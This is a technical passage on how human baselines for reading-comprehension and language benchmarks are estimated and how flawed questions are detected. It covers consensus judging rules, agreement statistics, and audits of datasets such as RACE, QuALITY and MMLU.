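SQuAD has this imbalance. Each question in its development and test sets has at least three answers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second as the human answer and the others as references. Humans scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the first version of the test set, and 82.3% and 91.2% on SQuAD 1.1, the version that became standard. *FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart, instead uses each of three answers in turn as the human answer and averages the results, so the score no longer depends on which answer came second. However, each answer is still scored against only two references.

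*NewsQA* had four English speakers answer 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set and compared their answers with a second group of crowd answers. The four speakers got 65.0% exact match and 80.7% F1, against 80.3% and 90.5% in the original estimate for the same set. The original estimate may be higher partly because it compared crowd workers with other crowd workers, most of whom had followed the same instruction to mark the shortest answer.

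SQuAD 2.0 adds more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer, which readers should mark as unanswerable. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, collected an average of 4.8 answers to each development and test question and chose the human answer by majority vote. In a tie, they preferred any answer to "unanswerable" and a shorter answer to a longer one. People scored 86.8% exact match and 89.5% F1 on the test set. (The paper prints 86.9%, but the public ranking has 86.831%.)

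Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang argue that the human score on SQuAD 1.1 is probably too low because it rests on a single person's answer to each question, and Tedeschi and colleagues agree. Comparing it with the SQuAD 2.0 score, which uses a majority vote, can't show how much too low it is, because the mix of questions also changed. From SQuAD 1.1 to 2.0, human exact match rose by 4.5 points while F1 fell by 1.7. Almost half of the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 (4,332 of 8,862) are unanswerable, and on those a person gets either full marks or nothing under both measures. The two measures would therefore have moved closer together even without the majority vote.

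### Giving people and models equal references

*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) corrects for the unequal number of references. The dataset consists of conversations in which one crowd worker asks questions about a section of a Wikipedia article and another, who alone can see the section, answers by marking text in it. Answers are about 12 words long in the test set, compared with three in SQuAD, and many questions have several good answers. Each test question has five references. *QuAC* scores a system by leaving out one reference at a time, comparing the system's answer with the remaining four, and averaging the five results. A person's answer is also compared with four references, so the system has no extra chance to match.

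By this method, people score 81.1% F1 on the test set and the best model in the paper scores 60.1%. These figures exclude about a tenth of the questions, on which people's own F1 was below 40%. The same human answers are therefore used both to filter the questions and to score people, an overlap that Sugawara and colleagues avoided. On all the questions, people score 74.7% and the model 57.8%, so the filter widens the gap from 16.9 to 21.0 points. Some of that increase is legitimate, because Choi and colleagues looked through the discarded questions and found many poor ones.

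An average F1 can also be misleading about individual questions. Two people's answers to an open-ended question may overlap only by half, so a system that scores 50% is doing as well as they are. A system that happens to reproduce one reference exactly gets 100%, which can offset bad answers elsewhere. Choi and colleagues therefore introduced the human equivalence score, the percentage of questions on which a system's F1 is at least as high as people's. A stricter version is the percentage of conversations in which the system reaches the human level on every question.

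The model that scored 60.1% F1 matched people on 54.8% of the test questions but in only 4.0% of the conversations. The paper's text gives 60% for questions, which matches neither the development nor the test figure in its table. People score 100% by definition, but any individual would score lower, because the human F1 on each question is an average and anyone's answers will fall below it on some questions.

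### Twenty people as one reader

How far one person scores below a group depends partly on how much the task leaves to judgment. In Natural Questions, annotators see a search query with a Wikipedia page and mark a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer within it, or report that the page has none. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 annotators do this for the same questions. For "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", the 25 gave 11 distinct short answers, all of them correct. Six marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Six chose longer phrases that named details such as the valve and the arteries, and five decided that no short answer was good enough.

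Kwiatkowski and colleagues then combined 20 of the annotators into one "super-annotator" and kept the other five as references. If at least 8 of the 20 marked an answer, the super-annotator gives the most common one. Otherwise, it returns "no answer". A question counts as answerable if at least two of the five references mark an answer, and the super-annotator then has to match one of those answers. Precision is the share of the super-annotator's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions it gets right.

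| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, one annotator | 80.4% | 67.6% | 73.4% |
| Long answers, 20 annotators combined | 90.0% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Short answers, one annotator | 63.4% | 52.6% | 57.5% |
| Short answers, 20 annotators combined | 79.1% | 72.6% | 75.7% |

These gains of 14 and 18 points do not mean that the 20 annotators read better than one person, because their votes show how opinion is divided, which one annotator cannot know. Suppose that 40% of annotators would mark a certain paragraph as the answer and the other 60% would say that the page has none. At least two of five references will then mark the paragraph 66% of the time, so a reader who always marks it is right that often. A randomly chosen annotator, who marks it 40% of the time, is right 47% of the time.

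The Natural Questions training data has 307,373 examples with one annotation each, and a model can learn from them to predict what most annotators would mark. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore warn that a model can beat a single annotator on this test, and they treat the super-annotator's score as the effective upper bound. Beating one annotator is thus weak evidence of superhuman reading.

### Briefly trained workers on GLUE

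People may also score badly because they have not learned what the labels mean. GLUE is a set of nine language tests on single sentences and pairs of sentences. Test takers judge whether a sentence is grammatical in one test, and whether one sentence follows from another in several others. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, used one method to estimate human performance on all nine. Crowd workers read short instructions for a task and practiced on 20 examples, whose answers they could reveal. Those who got at least 65% right went on to the main task. Five workers labeled each of 500 random test questions per task (145 for the smallest), and the majority label counted as the human answer. People averaged 87.1 over the nine tasks, and BERT, a leading language model of the time, averaged 80.5.

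Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative because the workers were not experts and had little training. On the grammar task, which is scored with a correlation measure on which 100 is perfect, five linguistics PhD students voting together had scored 71.3 in an earlier study, 4.9 points more than the crowd workers. On a task that asks whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, BERT got 89.3% and the workers 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write short instructions that fit the dataset's labels, whereas BERT had trained on 364,000 labeled examples. When they trained BERT on only 500, it got 75.4%.

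Majority voting, by contrast, raises the estimate, because the majority answer of five people is usually more accurate than one person's answer. The 87.1 figure is a conservative estimate of what well-trained people could score, but it may overstate what one briefly trained worker would score.

Nangia and Bowman also scored people on only the questions where all five workers agreed. The human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 to 10.2 points. The same five votes select the questions and score the people. This overlap biases the comparison less than in the guessers' example, because the workers had to agree with one another and not with the answer key. But people who all agree are usually right, so the rule still favors questions that people answer correctly.

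Tedeschi and colleagues found that the human scores for SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, were not all calculated the same way. On a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score of 80% averages the scores of individual sets of answers, which ranged from 79% to 82%. Most of the other human scores are for answers chosen by majority vote. On six of the ten tasks, people answered only 100 test questions, while the models answered the whole test set. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, those 100 are 3% of the test set, and the human score of 89% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Models have since passed the overall human scores on both GLUE and SuperGLUE.

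## Using agreement among judges to find invalid questions

A human score shows how often people miss the gold answer, but not whether the questions they missed were sound. To find flawed questions, benchmark builders ask several people to judge each one independently, then apply a consensus check, which keeps or rejects a question based on how many judges agree about it.

### How a consensus check works

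Each judge reads the passage, the question and the options, and decides whether the question has one correct answer, several or none. Judges should not see the gold answer, because people can usually find a reason for an answer once they know it is supposed to be right. A judge who finds one correct answer should also name it, because a verdict of only "sound" or "unsound" would not reveal errors in the answer key. If three judges agree that a question has a single answer but all pick an option other than the gold answer, the key is probably wrong.

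Most teams use two to five judges per question. They reject a question if all the judges object, if most do, or if any one does.

Builders usually discard the questions they reject, but some repair them. Before releasing OneStopQA, Berzak and colleagues tested the questions on 96 Prolific workers per article. Thirty-two people answered each question, once before reading the paragraph and once after. The team reviewed a question if fewer than half of the readers chose the gold answer after reading, if more than 30% chose the same wrong option, or if it was too easy to guess without the paragraph.

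### How many RACE questions are invalid?

The same team then used the items and design of its crowd test to compare the finished OneStopQA with RACE. Three Prolific workers judged each item, saying whether it had one correct answer, more than one or none, and marking the answers they considered correct. A question counted as invalid only if all three said it did not have exactly one correct answer.

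By this rule, 3.4% of OneStopQA's questions were invalid (2.5% when the judges saw the simplified paragraph and 4.3% when they saw the original). For RACE the rate was 18.3%, more than three times what Lai and colleagues had reported from a hand check, which counted a question as valid if it was unambiguous and had a correct answer. Lai and colleagues also had crowd workers label the kind of reasoning that questions required, and this gives another estimate because one of the five labels was "ambiguous or insufficient".

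| Who checked RACE | What counts as invalid | Middle school | High school | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 2017 | Ambiguous or no correct answer | 4.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Mechanical Turk workers, 2017 | Share of labels that were "ambiguous or insufficient" | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Prolific judges, 2020 | All three judges deny a unique answer | 8.0% | 22.5% | 18.3% |

The overall rates give more weight to high-school questions because RACE has more of them. In the 2020 sample, which had equal numbers from each level, the judges rejected about 99 of 648 questions, or 15.3%.

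The 2020 rule does not explain the gap, because unanimity is the strictest standard. Every question in the 18.3% had objections from all three of its judges, so the average judge must have objected to at least that share of the questions, and probably to more.

Careless clicking doesn't explain the unanimous objections either. The crowd and laboratory scores suggested that workers skipped the passage about 22% of the time. If judges were careless that often and then picked one of the three verdicts at random, all three would be careless on about 1% of questions and would all object by chance on only 0.3%. The same judges also objected to very few OneStopQA questions.

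Difficulty is a more plausible cause. RACE's high-school passages average 354 words, while OneStopQA's paragraphs average 112 to 139. Someone who cannot find the answer in a long passage may conclude that it isn't there, and three people can easily make that mistake on the same question. The much higher rate for high-school questions is consistent with this explanation.

The standard that judges applied probably matters too. One of the RACE questions that Lai and colleagues print asks about an author's attitude, and its options include "positive" and "enthusiastic". A student in an exam picks the better of the two, but a judge who has to say how many answers are correct may accept both. OneStopQA has fewer such questions, because its writers were told to avoid speculation and the team had already revised the questions that confused people.

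The 2017 figures are probably too low. Lai and colleagues were checking their own dataset, and they don't say how many people judged each question or whether the checkers could see the answer key. Their crowd workers had little reason to pick the "ambiguous" label when they could choose from four others.

The laboratory results suggest that well over 5.5% of RACE's questions are invalid, but they don't prove it. If only 5.5% were invalid, the 12 students, who scored 84.7%, must have missed about one in ten of the valid questions. They missed fewer than one in twenty questions on OneStopQA. Berzak and colleagues conclude that the students' errors on RACE come mainly from poor questions, and they based their 88.8% ceiling on the judges' verdicts. But RACE's valid questions may also be harder than OneStopQA's. The 18.3% is most safely read as the share of questions for which three online readers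 could not see a single right answer, although some of those questions probably have one.

The rate also leaves out invalid questions for which all three judges agree on one answer but the key gives another. RACE probably has some wrong keys, because one of its source websites stored the answers as images. Lai and colleagues extracted the answers with two text-recognition programs and dropped those on which the programs disagreed, but this cannot catch a teacher's mistake in the original key.

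### The rate depends on the rule

Suppose that 25% of a test's questions are invalid. Three judges work independently, and each flags an invalid question with probability 0.8 and a valid one with probability 0.1. All three flag an invalid question 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and a valid one 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If the builder rejects only the questions that all three flag, the estimated invalid-question rate is 0.25 × 51.2% + 0.75 × 0.1% = 12.9%. Other rules give very different rates.

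| Reject a question if flagged by | Invalid-question rate | Share of bad questions caught | Share of rejected questions that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges | 12.9% | 51.2% | 99.4% |
| At least two | 24.5% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| At least one | 45.1% | 99.2% | 55.0% |

The majority rule comes close to the true 25% here, but it does worse when bad questions are rare. If only 5% were bad, it would reject 7.1%, and more than a third of the rejected questions would be sound. With five judges instead of three, the unanimity rule would reject only 8.2% of the questions in the original example, because one dissenter is enough to keep a question. Readers therefore need to know both the rule and the number of judges to interpret a reported rate.

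If the judges of RACE had been this accurate and independent, a unanimous rate of 18.3% would imply that about 36% of its questions are bad. That is hard to believe. The independence assumption is probably wrong, since judges tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of the bad questions are obviously broken and every judge flags them, while each judge has a 50% chance of flagging each of the other 40%. Suppose also that a fifth of the good questions are hard, that each judge has a 50% chance of flagging each of those, and that no judge flags the rest. Each judge still flags 80% of the bad questions and 10% of the good ones, as before. But the unanimity rule now rejects 18.1% of all questions, the majority rule 27.5%, and the any-judge rule 36.9%.

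The rates move closer together because the judges' verdicts are more alike. If the verdicts were identical, the rates would all be 27.5%. A unanimous rejection is also weaker evidence that a question is invalid. About 10% of the questions that all three judges reject are now sound, compared with less than 1% when the judges worked independently. Hiring more judges doesn't solve this, because about 50 out of 100 would still object to each hard but sound question.

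### QuALITY's pipeline

One way to tell a hard question from an invalid one is to measure difficulty separately. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this in *QuALITY*, a multiple-choice test on stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. They hired 22 writers, most with a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers wrote ten questions each for every passage.

The team recruited judges on Mechanical Turk with a paid test of ten questions about a passage of roughly 3,000 words. Two questions were deliberately ambiguous, and the team ignored a third that turned out to be ambiguous by accident. To pass, workers had to answer all but one of the sound questions correctly, spot at least one of the two ambiguous ones, and recognize at least half of the sound ones as sound. The last requirement excluded people who called everything ambiguous. Of the 148 workers who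 finished the test, 45 passed. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether each question was ambiguous would meet the last two requirements about four times in ten, so most of the workers who failed probably did so on the reading questions.

In the untimed validation, these judges read a whole passage and answered all 20 questions about it. After each question, they said whether it had a single answer that was "the most correct", had two or more equally correct answers, or lacked a clear meaning or connection to the passage. This wording lets a judge accept a question with one best answer and a defensible second choice, which the three verdicts in the RACE check didn't clearly allow. Three judges validated each question in the training set, and five validated each one in the development and test sets.

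The other job was speed validation, in which five people saw a question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more seconds to answer. They got 48.2% right, compared with 83.8% on catch questions that a quick search could answer. If most of the five got a question wrong but it passed the untimed check, Pang and colleagues classified it as hard. The speed check identified valid questions that need careful reading. It didn't reject any, so a question wasn't treated as invalid just because people in a hurry missed it.

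The gold answer was the majority choice of the untimed judges and the writer. It differed from the writer's answer on about 4% of the questions. The team kept a question if one answer got more than half of the votes and most judges called the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4%) passed, and half of those were hard.

Some details of the process probably inflated the measured agreement among judges. A judge earned a 50-cent bonus for each question on which both the answer and the verdict matched the majority. This rewards careful reading, but it also rewards calling a doubtful question valid, since most people call most questions valid. If a judge disagreed with the question writers on at least 40% of a passage's questions, the team replaced that judge's answers with another person's. This removes careless readers, but it could also remove a careful reader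 who had noticed a bad set of questions. For ten passages, the disagreement persisted through several attempts, and the team kept all the votes.

Pang and colleagues then checked 367 of the questions they had kept. Three annotators new to the passage answered each question, and their votes did not affect the gold answer. The majority vote was right on 93.5% of the questions (97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones), and the annotators marked 98.5% as answerable and unambiguous.

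Asking people whether a question is sound may not catch every invalid question. The majority missed the gold answer on about 24 of the 367 questions, but annotators objected to only 1.5%. So on most of those 24, people picked other answers without noticing anything wrong with the question. Some of the 24 are probably hard, but others may have a wrong gold answer that seemed clear to the first set of judges.

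The whole process cost $9.10 per question, including the questions that the team threw out.

### Two rounds of agreement in NewsQA

For *NewsQA*, one group of crowd workers wrote questions after seeing only the headline and summary of a CNN article, so some questions had no answer in the full text. A second group read the article and marked an answer, reported that there was none, or rejected the question as nonsensical. An average of 2.73 people judged each question, with the aim that at least two would agree. *NewsQA* then added a second round of judging, because people can mark different wording as the answer even when the question is fine.

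They failed to agree on 43.2% of the questions. A third group saw the different answers to those questions and chose the best one or rejected them all. In the end, 86.0% of the questions had an agreed answer in the article, and for 9.5% there was agreement that the article gives no answer. The remaining 4.5% still had no agreement, and the builders marked them and kept them in the dataset.

Most of the first-round disagreement therefore did not come from bad questions, since people could usually recognize a good answer when they saw it beside the others. But choosing from a list is easier than marking an answer from scratch, so the second round might have produced agreement on poor answers. It probably mostly didn't, because human F1 differed by only 1.4 points between questions that needed the second round and those that did not.

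### Better questions or stricter checks?

Consensus checks happen after the questions are written. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, tested whether it is better to improve the writing. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions and collected about 1,500 questions from each group. The baseline group only wrote questions, and a second group also had to explain the answers. The other two groups took a tutorial and completed three practice rounds with feedback, after which the team kept the best writers. One of these groups got feedback from experts, and the other got it mostly from other crowd workers.

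Other workers checked the questions by answering them, with "invalid question / no answer" as a fifth option. The team discarded a question if no option won a majority or if most people chose "invalid". It discarded 4.2% of the baseline questions, 6.3% of those from the group that wrote explanations, 3.5% from the group with crowd feedback and 5.1% from the group with expert feedback. Training the writers made little difference to the share of invalid questions.

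Feedback made the questions harder, whether it came from crowd workers or experts. RoBERTa answered 88.8% of the baseline questions correctly, 81.8% of those from the crowd-feedback group and 81.3% of those from the expert-feedback group. The benefit of expert feedback was clearer on questions that drew unanimous votes, where people outscored RoBERTa by 13.9 points in the expert group, 9.7 in the crowd group and 7.0 in the baseline. Explanations didn't help, and about 48 of the 100 that the team examined were copies or near-copies of others. Crowd feedback probably achieved less than expert feedback because crowd workers judged questions less consistently. When they graded questions on criteria such as whether they were answerable and unambiguous, their agreement was 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts reached 0.65, but their grading took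 about 30 minutes per writer, so it is hard to do on a large scale.

### Why kappa and alpha can mislead

Alpha and a similar measure, Cohen's kappa, are the usual ways to report how well judges agree. Both subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. For two judges, kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is needed because raw agreement can be high by chance. Two judges who each mark 95% of questions as sound at random will agree 90.5% of the time. But when few questions are bad, chance agreement is so high that even good judges can barely exceed it. The table shows results on three tests for two judges like those in the earlier example, who each flag 80% of bad questions and 10% of good ones.

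| Share of bad questions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% | 0.49 |
| 25% | 78.5% | 0.46 |
| 5% | 81.3% | 0.20 |

The judges are equally skilled in all three cases, yet kappa falls by more than half while raw agreement rises. So a low kappa on a clean dataset doesn't prove that the judges were poor. It does show that a single judge's flag is unreliable there, since only 30% of the questions a judge flags in the last row are really bad. Pang and colleagues make a similar point about QuALITY, where most verdicts were "sound". They consider alpha less useful when verdicts are so lopsided, and report instead that individual judges agreed with the majority 92.6% of the time.

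A small share of bad questions does not always fully explain a low alpha. In *DRBENCHER*, Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) had experts review 354 computer-generated questions that each require looking up facts and doing a calculation. On 159 questions that two annotators judged, the annotators agreed 76.1% of the time, but alpha was only 0.30. Lee and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the small share of bad questions, about 20% to 25%, but this accounts for only part of it. With the same raw agreement and an even split between "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, alpha would still be only about 0.52, below the 0.667 that they cite as the minimum for reliable labels.

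The reported figures imply that both annotators objected to about 16 of the 159 questions and only one objected to another 38. When one annotator found a problem, the other usually didn't. The paper's first author settled these cases by going back to the source data, and the team ended up with 268 valid questions out of 354.

Most of the judges' disagreements were about ambiguity or about statements that the program had made up or exaggerated. Out-of-date facts caused 35% of all the errors but only 10.5% of the disagreements, because anyone can look up whether a number is current.

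### When disagreement is legitimate

People may disagree about ambiguity because they read differently, and neither reading has to be a mistake. The best evidence comes from natural language inference, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) reports an experiment in which 50 people rated each of 500 sentence pairs, using a slider to say how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. Excluding unreliable raters left about 39 ratings for each of 496 pairs.

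They then tested whether the ratings of a pair clustered around one value, as they would if there were a single truth and some noise, or around several. They fitted both patterns to some of the ratings and checked which one better predicted ten held-out ratings. For most pairs, the two predicted equally well. Where they differed, the pattern with several clusters nearly always predicted better, so the held-out raters split in the same way as the others. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, puts the share of pairs with this kind of plausible variation at 20% or more.

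Plank distinguishes such variation from errors such as slips of attention, and objects to discarding questions with low agreement because this wastes data and treats a reasonable minority view as noise. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, group ten sources of disagreement into unclear sentences, loose instructions and differences between annotators. For example, people may differ on whether "technological advances" implies advances in electronics. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes how some readers accept a small, plausible addition to what a text states, while others accept only what it states. The judges of RACE may have differed from the exam's teachers in the same way.

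The objection is weaker for multiple-choice tests. As Nangia and colleagues point out, a reader only has to find the option most likely to be correct, so a slightly ambiguous question can still have a clear best answer. In inference, there is often no clear best label, because two may be equally plausible. Nangia and colleagues also cite *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which treats disagreement as a natural property of a population but, by their account, recommends testing models on high-agreement data.

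A stronger concern for question answering is that filtering removes hard questions along with ambiguous ones. QuALITY's judges called hard questions sound a little less often than easy ones (92.8% against 95.1%), so a majority rule there removes few hard questions. A stricter rule removes many more, as the study by Nangia and colleagues shows. They collected ten votes on each of 500 questions per writing method. They used four of the votes, plus the writer's, to decide which questions to keep, and the other six to measure human accuracy. The table compares the baseline questions with those from writers who got expert feedback. Each gap is the human score minus the model's, in points. UnifiedQA is a model trained on 15 question-answering datasets.

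| Rule | Baseline questions kept | RoBERTa gap | UnifiedQA gap | Expert-feedback questions kept | RoBERTa gap | UnifiedQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority agrees | 482 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 464 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| At least four of five agree | 436 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 383 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| All five agree | 340 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 271 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Requiring all five votes to agree removed 42% of the harder, expert-group questions that the majority rule had kept, but only 29% of the baseline ones. Under the majority rule, people lead UnifiedQA by about the same amount on both sets, but when all five votes must agree, their lead is more than twice as large on the expert-group questions as on the baseline ones. With so few questions, these gaps could be off by several points, but a benchmark builder who reported results under only one rule would mislead readers about how much the choice of rule matters.

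Reporting results both with and without the filter is more useful than reporting either alone. Another way to handle an ambiguous question is to keep it and accept more than one answer. AmbigQA, a dataset built on Natural Questions, lists the plausible answers to an ambiguous question and pairs each with a reworded question that has only that answer. The question about when the US hockey team won the Olympics would become separate questions about the men's and women's teams, and 1998 would count as a correct answer. This approach suits short factual questions better than a test like RACE, where an ambiguous question often has two options that are both partly right.

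The best treatment depends on whether a question has one truth that everyone shares. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that separates an item's difficulty from its labelers' biases and from momentary noise. It includes a test of whether a task fits a shared truth or truths that vary from person to person. Fitting such a model requires each person's votes, but most benchmarks publish only the final answer key.

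Plank asks dataset builders to release the individual votes, even if only for a small part of the data. Berzak and colleagues released the data from their human experiments, so anyone who disagrees with requiring unanimity for RACE can recalculate the 18.3% under a majority rule.

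## Auditing a published dataset for flawed questions

Builders usually run consensus checks before they release a dataset. An audit looks for flawed questions in a dataset that people already use, as the Prolific judges did when they rejected 18.3% of RACE's questions. Published datasets often have thousands of questions and no record of how their builders settled doubtful cases, so most auditors check a sample and use it to estimate how many questions are flawed overall.

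### How an audit runs

Suppose a multiple-choice test has 5,000 questions and the auditors have time to check 200. They draw the 200 at random, without looking at any model's answers, so that easy and hard questions have the same chance of selection. Two people then answer each question without seeing the answer key, and note any other option they could defend. If both choose the answer in the key and neither has a doubt, the question passes. A third person reviews the remaining questions together with the key, the two answers and, if possible, the exam or textbook that the question came from. Some of these questions will have been flagged only because an auditor made a mistake.

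*MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how language models cope with misleading passages, reports an audit of 150 of its own finished questions, sampled without regard to the models' answers. Two reviewers checked each question and disagreed on only one, which asked about a Jamie Elliott while the passages named a James Harry Elliott. A third reviewer agreed that this was a flaw. The check was not blind, because the reviewers could see the gold answer.

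The auditors then classify each flaw. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit of MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, in which annotators checked whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option was the gold answer. Unclear wording includes contradictions, such as a GSM8K problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty. Questions can also lack context, like the MMLU econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" without giving the equation. A question can lose its only right answer when someone cuts five options to four, and it can have two right answers if one option is a synonym of another. The simplest flaw is a wrong gold answer. For example, a question in the arithmetic dataset SVAMP says "You had 14 bags" and asks how many bags there are, but its gold answer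 is 2.

The repair depends on the type of flaw. The cattle and bag examples come from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), who corrected wrong answer keys and kept those questions. They removed badly written questions because many had no simple fix.

Finally, the auditors estimate the share of flawed questions in the whole dataset. Suppose they find 12 among their 200, or 6%. The simplest 95% interval for a share p in a sample of n questions is

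p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 6% plus or minus 3.3 points, or 2.7% to 9.3%. This formula works poorly when few questions are flawed. Wilson's method, which moves the estimate slightly toward 50%, is more reliable and gives 3.5% to 10.2%. The full test could therefore have anywhere from about 170 to 510 flawed questions. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions: 48 flawed out of 800 gives 4.6% to 7.9%. If *MisleadQA*'s 150 questions are treated as a simple random sample, its one flaw is compatible with a rate between 0.1% and 3.7%.

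The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the auditors missed a third of the flawed questions in their sample of 200, the best estimate would be 9%, not 6%.

### Two audits with random samples

*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) audited a dataset that DeepMind researchers had built automatically from news articles and their bullet-point summaries. Each question was a bullet point with one name removed, and systems had to work out the missing name from the article. The researchers replaced every name with a numbered code to stop systems from relying on general knowledge.

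Chen and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen questions from the CNN part. In eight, the software had made a serious mistake about which words referred to the same person or thing. For example, it gave one group two different codes, so nothing connected the question to the sentence that answered it. Another 17 were so ambiguous or hard that they doubted people could answer them with confidence. Together these make up 25% of the sample, with an interval of about 18% to 34%. The 17 probably include some sound but difficult questions, since nobody tested them on other readers.

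Chen and colleagues concluded that systems would struggle to score much above 75%. Their neural network already scored 73.6% on the CNN test set, and an ensemble of five scored 77.6%. The ensemble could pass 75% because the true share of bad questions may be lower than 25% and systems sometimes guess right on them.

The audit also changes the comparison between the paper's two systems. On the 100 questions, the network got 74 right and a simpler classifier got 66. On the 75 questions without these problems, they got 70 (93%) and 60 (80%) right. This widened the network's lead from 8 points to 13 and left the network little room to improve.

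In the much larger MMLU audit, fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and traced questions to their original source where they could. They found flaws in more than 9% of the sample but estimated a rate of 6.49% for the whole exam. The two figures differ because the experts sampled 100 questions from each subject regardless of its size. For example, a test might have one subject with 100 questions, half of them flawed, and another with 900 questions, 2% of them flawed. An audit of 100 from each would find about 52 flawed questions in 200, or 26%. Weighting each subject by its size gives the correct figure, 6.8%.

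Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57 of its 100 questions, including 33 with wrong answer keys. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check five of the subjects. Their agreement on whether a question was flawed, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic, so the flaw rates in some subjects depend on who did the checking.

Removing the flawed virology questions raised the scores of ten leading models by 26 to 36 points. It also changed their ranking, though less than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th to first, but it was 16th in a longer public ranking and first in a list of ten. Among those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 sound questions remained, and all ten models got between 37 and 40 of them right, so differences of one or two questions decided most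 of the order.

Removing questions cannot explain some of the other changes. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%, which would be possible only if more than four-fifths of the questions were flawed. The scores before and after probably came from evaluations that differed in some other way. The MMLU audit is therefore good evidence about the flaw rate but weaker evidence about rankings.

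In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the others. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorized the answers during training. Memorization is the most likely explanation where the answer key is wrong, because a model can match the key on an unclear question without memorizing it, by reading the question as its author did.

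### Checking only the questions that models miss

When a model gets 95% of a test right, many of the flawed questions are probably among the few it missed. Reviewing those takes much less work than checking a random sample. Vendrow and colleagues did this for 15 older benchmarks on which models had stopped improving. They gave a set of questions from each benchmark to current models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a reliable model should be able to score 100% on them.

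They found flaws in 27 of 300 GSM8K questions (9%) according to their table, though their introduction gives 5%. The review that the AI Index cites put GSM8K's rate at 42%, so the two audits must have applied very different standards or checked very different questions. The removal rate was highest for VQA v2.0, a set of questions about pictures, where they removed 352 of 600 questions. Among the text benchmarks, it was highest for reading comprehension, where they removed 41 to 86 of the 250 questions in each of three sets. Many of these reading questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. Others came from the unanswerable part of SQuAD 2.0, including "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowd worker made by changing "is" to "isn't".

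Cleaning changed the models' average number of errors by very different amounts.

| Benchmark | Average errors before | Average errors after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 18.8 of 300 | 4.3 of 273 | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| GSM8K | 10.1 of 300 | 5.2 of 274 | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 of 200 | 15.0 of 195 | 91.7% | 92.3% |

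Flawed questions caused about three-quarters of the errors on SVAMP, but nearly all the errors on Winograd were model mistakes. A model's last few errors on a benchmark therefore may not all come from flawed questions. Revising the questions can change accuracy more on harder tests. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that revising Humanity's Last Exam raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on average.

Reviewing only the questions that models got wrong doesn't measure the share of flawed questions in the whole dataset, because nobody has checked the questions that models got right. Vendrow and colleagues therefore call their counts lower bounds. Every model might read an ambiguous question the same way its author did, and that question would then never be reviewed.

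In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, texts and sounds, in which each item has a label such as "tiger" instead of a gold answer. They trained a model on each set and flagged items whose label the model scored as unlikely. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged item (or a random sample in the two largest sets), and an item counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted its label. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for a collection of quick drawings.

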